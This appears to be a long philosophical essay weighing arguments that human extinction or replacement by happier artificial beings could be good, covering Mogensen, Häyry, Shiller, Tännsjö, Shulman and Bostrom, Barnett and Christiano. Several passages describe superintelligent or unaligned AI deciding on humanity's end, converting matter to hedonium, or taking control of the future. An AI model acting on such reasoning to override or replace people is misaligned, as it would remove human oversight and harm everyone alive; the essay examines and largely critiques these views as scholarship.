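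We might also spread suffering to places that now have none. And a new civilisation might not have time to evolve before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in which case our extinction could prevent the colonisation of space from Earth. Knutsson doesn't try to settle which considerations are stronger. Both theories require a forecast of what surviving humans would do, which is at least as uncertain as the welfare of chickens.

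Mogensen asks whether human survival is morally desirable at all. He notes that Parfit, in the last book published in his lifetime, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good, not that they will. The philosopher Todd May, who is more pessimistic, thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because we torment so many animals and will probably torment more.

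### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

So far, we have assumed that enough happiness could always outweigh the suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen sets out an argument, without endorsing it, that some lives are so full of suffering that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many excellent lives are added with it. On this view, if just one of the 90 billion future people had such a life, Continue would rank below Empty extinction.

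The argument has two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
2. For any number of good lives, there is some number of mildly bad lives that outweighs them.

Mogensen also makes three structural assumptions. The first is that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. The second is that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The third is that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on people who are unaffected by the difference between them.

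He begins by showing that *one* tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as, say, 1,000 mildly bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2,000 mildly bad ones, since we can exchange the tortured lives one at a time. Likewise, ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion mildly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise.

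By the second premise, for any number of good lives, there is some number of mildly bad lives that outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives together, so it outweighs the good lives too.

Some philosophers have cited stories like Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which the happiness of a city depends on the misery of one child, to support the view that one person's suffering can outweigh the happiness of many. Mogensen doubts that the story supports this view, because he thinks readers sympathise with the citizens who leave because the city is *using* the child. One can condemn that without thinking the child's suffering outweighs everyone's happiness. When he imagines that the child lives far away and the city gains nothing from the child's suffering, but that a rescue would destroy the city, he no longer has the same reaction.

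The argument is also less damaging than the world-exploder in two respects. The threshold could be so extreme that we can't be confident anybody will ever fall below it. Its conclusion is only about the value of outcomes, so there may be other reasons to preserve humanity.

Total utilitarians can block the argument by rejecting its first premise. By their reckoning, if ten billion people have lives at −100, more than 1,000 billion lives at −1 would be worse in total. This is called the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers find it very hard to believe. Dropping the assumption that we can always rank two populations doesn't help much. Mogensen shows that no amount of happiness could then outweigh some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10²⁸, and if one in a billion billion of them had such a life, the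 total would be ten billion.

One can also question the second premise. A version of the theory called lexical total utilitarianism represents each person's welfare with two numbers. The first covers what is deep and important, such as autonomy or a meaningful life, and the second covers more trivial pleasures and pains. We total each number separately and compare the first totals, using the second only to break ties. If human lives score above zero on the first number and chickens score zero, no quantity of mildly bad chicken lives could outweigh the human ones. In the running example, the harm to animals could be 6,000 or six million without making extinction better.

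This is a large change to make to get the answer we want. On the simplest version, the tiniest gain in meaning would justify any amount of mild suffering, although the philosopher Jacob Nebel has proposed a rule under which very small gains count for less. The change also helps only if the chickens' suffering is mild. If Shields is right about them, their suffering might well belong with the things that are deep and important.

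### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that reaches the world-exploder's conclusion out of kindness. Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. According to Gloor's summary in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, people build the machine to help with ethical deliberation, and it comes to understand their values better than they do.

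In the German version of his essay, Metzinger (2017) has the machine conclude that minimising suffering must be its most important goal. Because it also knows that no being can suffer from its own non-existence, it infers that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. On Metzinger's account, humans can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a drive to survive that distorts their judgement. The machine decides to act benevolently.

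The machine's superior knowledge supports its conclusion less than it seems to. A total utilitarian can agree that nobody suffers from not existing, and reply that nobody enjoys anything by not existing either. To conclude from this that non-existence is better, the machine has to put the prevention of suffering first, a value judgement that no amount of information about brains can establish. Existence bias doesn't establish it either. A drive to survive would explain why people think life is good even if it isn't, but it would be just as useful to creatures whose lives really were good. Existence bias is therefore a reason to be less sure that life is good, but it isn't evidence that life is bad.

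It also seems odd to say that non-existence is in the interest of *future* beings. Da Silva's point that extinction can't harm people who never exist applies equally to benefits. If the machine prevents these beings from existing, there is less suffering in the history of the world, but the beings themselves don't benefit.

### Adding a need for autonomy

Negative utilitarians can also try to change what they minimise. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, found no version based on pleasure and pain satisfactory, but thought that two versions based on preferences deserved further study. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, starts instead from what he says are two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life. In his view, frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first, and bad independently of any suffering it causes. He adds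 a deferral clause, under which the theory gives no final answer when reducing one party's frustration would increase another's, and leaves such cases to a wider ethical inquiry.

Häyry applies this to a Big Red Button that would make humanity disappear instantly. He argues that continued existence involves suffering and frustration, but humanity can collectively accept them, so nobody has a duty to press the button. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives, but not the lives of those who want to go on. If everyone agreed to stop having children, Häyry would consider that a rational choice, but not a moral duty. He cautiously extends the protection against being killed to animals, since they generally behave as if they want to survive.

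Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's “Exit Duty Generator”*, thinks the change is unnecessary. He argues that the loss of autonomy already counts as suffering when somebody feels it, and doesn't matter morally when nobody does. He accepts that if a scientist made the Earth vanish in a thousandth of a second, nobody would be worse off, so killing one person in a robbery is more reprehensible than instantly abolishing the human race. He calls this result "grotesquely counterintuitive" and says he wouldn't press the button.

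His reply shows why Häyry needs autonomy to matter even when its loss goes unnoticed. But this second need wouldn't be enough to rule out pressing the button if Häyry simply added up frustrations. Pressing it would override the wishes of ten billion people once, while not pressing it would allow all the pain and thwarted plans of another 90 billion, so pressing it could easily cause less frustration in total. The deferral clause prevents this trade, and Häyry admits that it introduces a rule-based constraint that takes his theory outside standard utilitarianism.

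## Replacement by artificial beings with better lives

Extinction without replacement raises total welfare only when the future would otherwise be bad. Replacing humanity could raise total welfare no matter how good our future would be, because our successors might have better lives or be more numerous. A total utilitarian who expects humanity to flourish can therefore conclude that humanity should end.

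In Knutsson's case of Suboptimal Earth, the beings who replace everyone killed could be genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines. Suboptimal Earth is the Earth we know, with its wars and factory farms, so a defender of the killing could at least point to the misery it would end. Nobody suffers in Suboptimal Paradise, so the only reason for killing everyone there is that the replacements would have more well-being in total. If every life in Continue were free of suffering and still scored 60, a total utilitarian would have sufficient reason to choose a violent replacement worth 6,001, as long as nothing better was available.

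### Tännsjö on stepping aside

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is a total utilitarian who has written warmly about replacement. In a 2016 newspaper article, which Knutsson translates, he argues that it is good for each of us to die eventually, because we make room for people who see the world with fresh eyes. He applies the same reasoning to our species, arguing that if we could create beings who were wiser, more peaceful and better at enjoying life than we are, we should step down in their favour. He guesses that the process will start with genetically improved beings and continue with artificial intelligences, and he pictures a night sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot".

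Knutsson adds that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never favoured killing people to replace them, and that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual process in mind. Tännsjö states this view as his own, whereas AI Frontiers attributes a similar vision, of a cosmos filled with blissful AIs, to utilitarians at AI companies.

The comparison with individual death is weaker than it looks. Old people die whatever anyone decides, so we may as well be glad that they make room for others. But humanity could go on having children for a very long time, and would have to choose to stop.

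In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö (2021) imagines that he is the last human and that a posthuman species is about to take over. Its members are more intelligent and happier than humans, and they are also smaller, so they need fewer resources to live well. He thinks it would be all right for the human species to die with him, because only happiness and unhappiness ultimately matter, regardless of who has them.

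Most of the article, however, is a plea to save humanity from climate change, even if that means a global despotism. He thinks human extinction "without a better replacement" would be a sad fact. He holds both positions because he wants as much happiness as possible to exist.

### Shiller's argument

One can also defend gradual replacement without being a utilitarian. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) begins with two assumptions about technology. The first is that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness and friendship. The second is that it will be comparatively easy to build these minds without our defects. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy, so we age and fall ill, want things we can't have, and are often cruel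 to each other.

Shiller adds to these assumptions the *Future Beneficence Principle*, the moral claim that we should make life much better for future generations whenever the sacrifice to us is comparatively small, even if our choice changes who will exist. He needs the last clause because replacement exchanges one set of future individuals for another and doesn't make any future human happier.

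The argument then goes as follows:

1. Human lives fall well short of the best possible lives.
2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives come much closer to the best, and who use resources more efficiently.
3. Resources are finite, so what we spend on future humans we can't spend on these beings.
4. Switching to artificial beings would greatly benefit future generations and cost us comparatively little.
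5. So we should switch.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for them. He calls this the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should go further and replace all animal life too, since wild animals suffer so much.

### From not harming the future to improving it

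Shiller supports his principle by comparing it with one that most people already accept. It seems wrong to make ourselves somewhat better off if future generations lose far more than we gain. Burning fossil fuels for profit, for example, seems wrong even though our choice of energy policy will affect who is born, so many of the people who suffer from climate change will owe their existence to that choice. He argues that if we accept this duty not to make the future worse, we have no good grounds for rejecting a duty to make it better.

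When our choice determines who will exist, we can't lower or raise the well-being of any particular future person. We can only choose between a group of people who will be better off and a different group who will be worse off. So even if lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it, that difference doesn't apply here, and a duty not to choose the worse-off group is also a duty to choose the better-off one.

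We could still measure both against the future that would occur if we did nothing special. Shiller doubts that such a baseline exists when the future depends so heavily on our choice. His doubt is plausible for most long-range policies, but replacement seems to have a fairly clear default, in which nobody builds successors and people go on having children.

He also argues that nearly every major policy will do both good and harm in the distant future. If only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything, so benefits to future people must carry some weight. But this doesn't establish all he needs, because someone could let benefits offset the harms of a policy we have other reasons to adopt, and still deny that benefits to beings who don't yet exist are a reason to replace ourselves.

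### Choosing the best child

Shiller also draws on the *Principle of Procreative Beneficence*, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. Under this principle, people who are going to have a child should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices about human reproduction in mind, but Shiller extends the principle to a choice between human and artificial offspring, since he thinks it makes no moral difference whether a child is made of silicon or comes from our bodies. In his view, we should prefer the artificial child if it would have the better life. He relies on his own principle as well because he thinks the benefits to all later generations strengthen the case.

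Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, credits the philosopher John Danaher with making the same extension in 2018. He objects to Savulescu's principle itself because it would require parents to set aside their own interests for the sake of the best possible child. A more modest alternative is that parents should make sure any child they have can expect a good life. Human children could meet that standard even if artificial ones would have better lives.

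But Balistreri doubts that human children would go on meeting this modest standard. If machines outperform people at everything that matters to society, they may take the jobs and positions of power, leaving humans at the margins with little chance of a satisfying life. In that case, even the modest standard could favour artificial offspring. He considers keeping humans in separate communities with few or no intelligent machines, though these humans might lose the benefits of working with the machines. So the prospects of human children would depend partly on how many artificial ones other people had already created.

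### What Shiller does not claim

Shiller's proposal is less alarming than his thesis sounds, because he rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it and doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end because one generation has artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation is much smaller than the last. He suggests that the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial offspring for company.

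He also leaves open whether it would be wrong for us to refuse. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having human children. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do as a species.

It is unclear whether Shiller's ban on force follows from his principle. In the running example, Violent replacement takes 300 from present people and gives 10,600 more to those who come after them. If "comparatively low" means low compared with the gain, a loss of 300 qualifies. If it means that present people remain nearly as well off as before, losing half of a lifetime's welfare doesn't qualify. Shiller seems to mean the latter, since he says that extinction must be possible "in relative comfort". On the first reading, he would need a separate moral rule against killing, which he can add because he isn't committed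 to utilitarianism.

Shiller's thesis also differs from total utilitarianism on which successors are good enough to replace humans. A total utilitarian would choose 200 billion successors at a welfare of 40 over 90 billion humans at 60, since their total welfare would be larger. His thesis wouldn't apply here, because each successor would have a worse life than a human.

### Three objections and three ways out

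Human imperfection may make our lives better, because people value overcoming obstacles, and a life in which we got everything we wanted might be happy but meaningless. Shiller accepts this, but thinks we could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. We also don't try to give our children flaws, such as being bad with money, so that overcoming them will mean more.

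Perhaps we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects this to be harder than creating artificial beings from scratch, because our bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space, though, so the same resources could support more artificial beings. From here on, his argument depends on efficiency as well as on better lives.

The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that designed beings could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He also says we could keep a few humans in small communities. These communities would preserve the species, which is a large concession from someone arguing for extinction, but they would use hardly any of the resources he wants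 to free.

Shiller then identifies three places where a sceptic might reject the argument:

- *Artificial minds may be impossible, or we may never know whether we have created one.* He considers this reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge. But it leaves the moral question unanswered, so a sceptic who relies on it may have to accept replacement after a scientific discovery.
- *Humans may have a value that nothing else can easily replace.* He can't see what it would be. Artificial beings couldn't have our natural origin, but he thinks treating that as a chief virtue is ad hoc.
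- *We may owe very little to future generations.* He calls this an extreme view with few adherents.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity collectively has absolute intrinsic value and that its extinction would be a loss. They still propose preparing artificial successors as a fallback in case a catastrophe such as runaway climate change is about to destroy us anyway. The relevant comparison is then between replacement and Empty extinction, which in the running example is 16,600 against 600. Someone who would never give up Continue for Gradual replacement could still want successors if Continue were no longer possible.

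### Why efficiency leaves humans with nothing

We can work out what total utilitarians should do with a fixed stock of resources. Call the stock *R*, and suppose that humans get *x* and successors get the rest. If each unit yields *h* points of welfare when humans use it and *s* points when successors do, the sum is

*hx* + *s*(*R* − *x*) = *sR* − (*s* − *h*)*x*.

Whenever *s* is greater than *h*, every unit that goes to humans lowers the sum, so the best value of *x* is zero. Even if successors are only 1% more efficient, humans should get nothing rather than a slightly smaller share.

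Suppose the 90 billion future humans in Continue would use the same resources as the 200 billion successors in Gradual replacement. Those resources would produce a total welfare of 5,400 with humans and 16,000 with successors, almost three times as much. There are 2.2 times as many successors as humans, and each successor's life is one-third better, so the larger population contributes more to the increase than the better lives do.

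The same equation gives the cost of keeping some humans. As a fraction of the greatest possible sum, it is

(*x*/*R*)(1 − *h*/*s*).

As long as human lives are good, the expression in the second bracket is less than one, so the fraction of welfare lost is smaller than the fraction of resources that humans use. In the example, the expression is about 0.66. If humans get 1% of the resources, 900 million of them can live at a welfare level of 60, and the future sum falls from 16,000 to 15,894. If they get 0.01%, nine million can live at that level, and the loss is just over one point.

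This assumes that each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that a group needs four times the resources to get twice the welfare. Total welfare would still be 5,400 if humans had all the resources and 16,000 if successors had them all. But the best division would give humans about 10% of the resources, for a total welfare of roughly 16,890. In general, humans should get some resources if the first unit they receive would add more welfare than the last unit going to successors.

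Diminishing returns for successors alone might not be enough. If successors' returns diminished in the same way but humans' returns stayed constant, the last 1% of the resources would add about 80 points if given to successors and only 54 if given to humans, so humans would again get nothing.

Returns probably wouldn't diminish for successors as a group either. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, but a utilitarian with resources to spare could create another successor instead of giving more to an existing one. Returns would fall only if later successors added less value for the same resources, perhaps because the remaining materials were poorly suited to computers or because exact copies of a mind didn't count as additional individuals.

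### Super-beneficiaries

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar problem for utilitarians in 1974. He imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarians would seemingly have to sacrifice everybody to them. Parfit found it hard to imagine a single life millions of times more worth living than the best human life, but pointed out that a large enough population could have the same effect.

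Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that AI could make something like the utility monster real. They prefer the term *super-beneficiary*, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and describe nine ways digital minds might qualify.

Some of these depend on digital minds needing less time and fewer resources than humans. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind quickly, while a human baby takes nine months and then needs years of care. Digital minds don't need farmland or protection from the weather. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. Computers also operate millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might experience thousands of years of life in one calendar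 year. Speed has limits, because each further increase takes more resources as hardware approaches what is physically possible.

Digital minds might also be happier. Human pleasures fade with repetition, and designers could remove that limit. They might also create pleasures more intense than any we can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that extreme pain was more useful in evolution than extreme pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter can improve them nearly as much. Designers wouldn't have to preserve this imbalance.

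Other routes depend on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what you want, designers could create minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy. If it includes achievement, friendship or moral virtue, digital minds might surpass us in all of them. Finally, the minds that turn resources into welfare most efficiently might be much larger or smaller than ours, since it would be a coincidence if human brains were the best size for this.

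*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse how much each digital mind would benefit from resources with how many digital minds there would be. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual who gets more from resources than a human does, but one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds will outnumber us. The objection is fair, since being part of a large population doesn't make anyone a super-beneficiary. Total utilitarians reach the same conclusion either way, but people who care about how individuals fare may see a big difference between one being with an overwhelming claim and a billion beings with ordinary claims.

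Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds pose a problem for non-utilitarians too. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds with the same moral status as humans can multiply rapidly. The payments would have to shrink until humans couldn't live on them. To avoid this, the government would have to favour humans or restrict reproduction by digital minds, and either policy would violate principles that many people accept.

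They write that if everyone complies with simple utilitarianism, we ought to give all our resources to super-beneficiaries once they exist, and let humanity perish when we are no longer useful.

If a still more efficient kind of mind became possible, the same reasoning would require the successors to be replaced in turn. The eventual replacement might be nothing like Tännsjö's wise and peaceful beings or Shiller's good-humoured ones. For a hedonist, it might be "hedonium", which Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, defines as matter organised in the best possible way for generating pleasurable experience.

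### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend letting humanity perish. They compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian should regard the divided policy as about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as desirable as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer.

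The proposal depends on that wealth, because 0.01% of the original resources in the running example would support only nine million people. If digital minds increased resources ten-thousandfold, the same share would support all 90 billion future humans.

But greater wealth doesn't make the sacrifice smaller for a total utilitarian. Keeping 90 billion humans lowers the sum by 10,600 whether we have the original resources or ten thousand times as much. The loss falls from 66% of the maximum to less than 0.007% only because the maximum has grown. A total utilitarian judges acts by sums, not percentages, so the divided policy is still wrong if the better one is available. Shulman and Bostrom defend the divided policy mainly as a compromise between different moral views and interests, and as a hedge against moral error.

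Bostrom had already proposed a similar division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Haggstrom (2014) quotes and criticises the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom imagines that we tell a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right, and that hedonistic utilitarianism turns out to be correct. The AI might then convert all the matter it can reach into hedonium. We would probably all die, because simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure. He suggests setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium. He admits that anyone who prefers this option isn't always putting moral permissibility first, but thinks they could still be giving morality great weight.

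Haggstrom disagrees, arguing that the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice because they would contain the same hedonium either way. The decision affects only the Milky Way, which might contain 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the smaller number would be vastly worse than every other immoral act in history. He compares Bostrom's appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

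Haggstrom is right about what utilitarianism implies. He shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way for humans, but denies that this preference is consistent with taking morality as seriously as Bostrom claims to. A reader with the same preference could instead conclude that morality isn't only about maximising pleasure. But anyone who would give humans a galaxy has to explain why humans may have it when so many happier beings could live there.

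### Whether the successors would have any welfare

If artificial beings can't have welfare, Gradual replacement would be worth 600, the same as Empty extinction, however many machines there were. Shulman and Bostrom argue that having nine routes to super-beneficiaries makes it more likely that at least one will work. But the routes are not independent, because all nine fail if welfare requires consciousness and computers can't be conscious.

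Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. Shiller also assumes this, but sketches an argument for it in a footnote. If artificial parts could do everything that neurons do, we could assemble them into beings that act as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to think that they also have experiences like ours. He compares this with our reasons for attributing experiences to animals, which behave like us because of similar cognitive processes.

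The argument is about machines that reproduce the workings of a brain, and it gives much less support to the idea that today's language models have experiences. These models learn from human writing, so they could describe joy or pain convincingly whether or not they felt any. Their behaviour can closely resemble ours without having a similar cause. This doesn't show that they feel nothing, and there is still no agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

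Lavazza and Vilaça allow that successors might be worth having if they were rational but not conscious. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, replies with a thought experiment. Suppose you could greatly extend your life, but would spend the extra years like a sleepwalker. You might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or become a brilliant pianist, but you would experience none of it. Few people would want those years, and a civilisation of unconscious machines seems no more valuable, whatever it achieved.

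Someone who thinks welfare is the satisfaction of preferences could disagree. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can attribute preferences to a machine on the basis of its behaviour, without deciding whether it is conscious. But they add that a designer could create minds whose only wish is that there be at least fourteen stars. Such a wish is already satisfied, and keeping it satisfied takes no resources. On Singer's debit view, creating and satisfying it would achieve nothing. Preference utilitarians who reject that view need some other reason to exclude such wishes, or they may have to accept replacing humanity with machines that have them.

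## Whether the successors must themselves be utilitarians

If humanity's successors were machines whose only wish was that there be at least fourteen stars, satisfying that wish might not count as welfare. The machines would also decide what happens to the resources once humans were gone, and they would have no reason to use them for anybody's happiness.

A being can add to total welfare by *having* welfare, as a contented cow does without any interest in ethics, or by *producing* it, as an unfeeling machine would if it ran hospitals well. A *moral patient* is a being whose own welfare matters morally. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 post in which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes whether an AI is a moral patient from whether its preferences are good ones to put in charge. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two, and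 go from caring how an AI fares to welcoming whatever it chooses to do. We rarely make that mistake about humans, since we can think a tyrant's pain is bad for him without thinking it entitles him to rule.

### Where the successors' aims come in

The total utilitarian test for acts depends only on the sum of welfare, so the beliefs of the beings who enjoy that welfare make no difference in themselves. In the running example, 200 billion successors with lives at 80 add 16,000 whether or not they are utilitarians. The 5,400 for future humans doesn't depend on their being utilitarians either, and few humans are. But if believing the theory made people anxious about every wasted hour, a total utilitarian would have a reason to prefer successors who did not believe it.

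But the 16,000 rests on a forecast of what the successors would choose to do. Suppose they wanted a population of only ten billion, each with a welfare of 80, and used everything else to build monuments. They would then add 800, and the total for Gradual replacement would fall from 16,600 to 1,400, far below Continue's 6,000. At a welfare of 80 each, it would take 67.5 billion successors to match the total welfare of the humans they replaced. The successors' aims therefore bear on step 2, the factual claim that the greatest sum may require humanity's end.

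### Four kinds of successor

Consciousness and an interest in welfare can come apart, which gives four cases. The table assumes that only conscious beings have welfare.

| | They aim to create welfare | They have other aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Conscious** | Their own welfare, plus that of the minds they create | Their own welfare, as a by-product of whatever they do |
| **Unconscious** | Only the welfare of the minds they create | None, unless they create conscious minds for some other purpose |

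Even if humanity's successors were conscious utilitarians, they would have no special reason to fill the world with beings like themselves. They would create whichever minds turned resources into welfare most efficiently, and a mind that is good at planning a civilisation might not be especially good at experiencing welfare.

Conscious beings whose aims are not utilitarian could still have a great deal of welfare. For example, a civilisation of paperclip makers might be delighted by each new paperclip. A total utilitarian would count that delight even though the goal seems pointless to us, as many human goals do. It is uncertain how much delight there would be, since nobody in this civilisation is trying to increase it.

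Unconscious utilitarians would have no welfare of their own, but they could be excellent successors if they built happy minds and looked after them. The thought experiment about living on as a sleepwalker doesn't count against them, because their world would contain plenty of conscious beings. A more serious worry is that they might fill the universe with things that only behaved as if they were happy. Having never felt anything, they would have to rely on human descriptions and theories of pleasure, which might be mistaken, and they would have no experience of their own to check these against.

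If our successors were unconscious and not utilitarians, the total for Gradual replacement would usually be 600, the same as for Empty extinction. But it could be lower. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps steer behaviour, so an AI with no interest in welfare might build workers that suffer, if suffering made them work better. If the workers' lives added up to −1,000, the total would be −400, which is worse than if nobody had followed us. Such successors might also spread through space and take resources that conscious aliens would otherwise have used.

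So a total utilitarian needs the successors to be either conscious or utilitarian, but not necessarily both. If they are neither, only luck would produce anything that outweighs the loss of humanity.

### Barnett's case for indifference

Alignment research aims to make AI systems share or serve human preferences. Many people in the field assume that a future run by *unaligned* AIs, whose preferences differ from ours, would be nearly worthless. Barnett (2024) argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that total utilitarians have no clear reason to agree. Total utilitarianism doesn't favour human preferences over others, and AIs will probably satisfy their own preferences whether or not these match ours. Alignment therefore looks, at first, roughly neutral on utilitarian grounds.

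Barnett considers two ways in which alignment might not be neutral. Aligned AIs could be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create conscious beings.

He points out that octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a very primitive creature that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different brains, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories of consciousness also describe it in terms of how a system processes information, which doesn't rule out machines. And aligned and unaligned AIs would probably learn from much the same human data, so there is little reason to expect only the aligned ones to be conscious.

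The last of these points seems to me the best of the three, if "me" is any total utilitarian weighing them.

Octopuses and humans both evolved as animals with bodies to protect, while AI systems develop very differently, so the octopus is weak evidence about machines. Shared training data does suggest that consciousness gives us no reason to prefer aligned AIs to unaligned ones, but that comparison leaves out humans. If no AI is conscious, a future in which aligned AIs serve humans still contains human welfare, while one in which unaligned AIs have replaced humans contains none.

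Barnett thinks humans have only a weak desire to create conscious beings, one that AIs could easily match. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which is becoming less common, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Most people would rather keep a forest wild than build data centres there for happy digital minds. If humans keep control of AI, he expects them to spend most of the proceeds on themselves and their families. Unaligned AIs trained on human writing would probably pick up our moral concepts but not our exact preferences, and might turn out more utilitarian than we are.

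Barnett concludes that the value of alignment is unclear for a total utilitarian, and plausibly about neutral. These are different conclusions, because even if we can't tell which of two futures is better, one may be enormously better than the other, and finding out which would be worth a lot. He still thinks alignment is clearly valuable, because it would protect the people now alive.

### Is it partiality to prefer humans?

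*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. Barnett compares unaligned AIs to human children, who also grow up to have values their parents don't share, and says he would be happy to give such AIs legal rights and some control over the future.

In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett later used this to criticise people who want to slow AI development. They often appeal to Bostrom's argument for putting safety far ahead of speed. Barnett replies that the argument applies better to an asteroid strike, which would leave nothing behind, than to a takeover by AIs, which might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxies. He argues that anyone who treats the two disasters as equally bad must be adding a preference for the human species. He compares replacement by AI to each human generation dying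 and leaving the world to the next.

He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay without any such preference, by showing that AIs would lack consciousness, cause immense suffering or care less about welfare than humans do. He complains that advocates of delay seldom argue for these claims.

The complaint may accurately describe what people write, but it doesn't establish that they are partial to their species. A person may prefer humans because we know that humans are conscious and that some of them care about the welfare of others, and we don't know either of these things about future AIs. This is a judgement about evidence, and it would apply equally to an unfamiliar biological species. Barnett answers that our ignorance is symmetrical, since AI civilisation could turn out much better than ours as well as much worse. If so, our ignorance doesn't favour replacement either, and a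 total utilitarian who accepted his reasoning would have no grounds for asserting step 2.

### Christiano on good successors

Christiano asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see inherit the universe. He rejects the comparison of AIs to children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and maximising something like profit. Because people can design AIs to attract sympathy, such a company might be very good at seeming human, and anyone who doubted that it deserved the universe would then look like a moral monster.

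He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. This is a demanding standard. Suppose that, in the running example, an aligned AI would lead to a future worth 16,600 and extinction would leave 600. The gamble is then worth 15,000 on average, so a good successor would have to add at least 14,400, or 90% of the 16,000 added in Gradual replacement.

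Christiano guessed that leaving an unaligned AI to flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could move his estimate down to 0% or above 90%. A quarter of the 16,000 is 4,000, which is less than future humans would have contributed, while 90% is 14,400, which is far more. His range is therefore too wide to settle whether replacing humans would produce more value.

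He also argues that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, using a thought experiment that he admits is strange. Suppose we simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then give that civilisation control of our world. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain another from whoever was simulating it, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could exploit the scheme by accepting a new world without giving up their old one, so we should hand over control only to a civilisation that would do the same for others.

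Christiano looks for something like reciprocity in a successor, and a civilisation could have that without being utilitarian. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* points out that he leaves this "niceness" vague, that a simulated civilisation might fake it, and that the simulated people might suffer. A total utilitarian would also have little reason to end humanity and replace it with such a civilisation, because beings with values much like ours would probably do about as much good with the same resources as we would, apart from whatever they saved by running on computers.

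Christiano and Barnett are partly answering different questions. Barnett asks what follows from total utilitarianism, which Christiano finds unappealing and gives little weight. But they also disagree about a factual question that matters to utilitarians. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences will matter far more than its experiences, because a civilisation is unlikely to produce much valuable experience if nobody in it is trying to.

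### A model of deliberate effort

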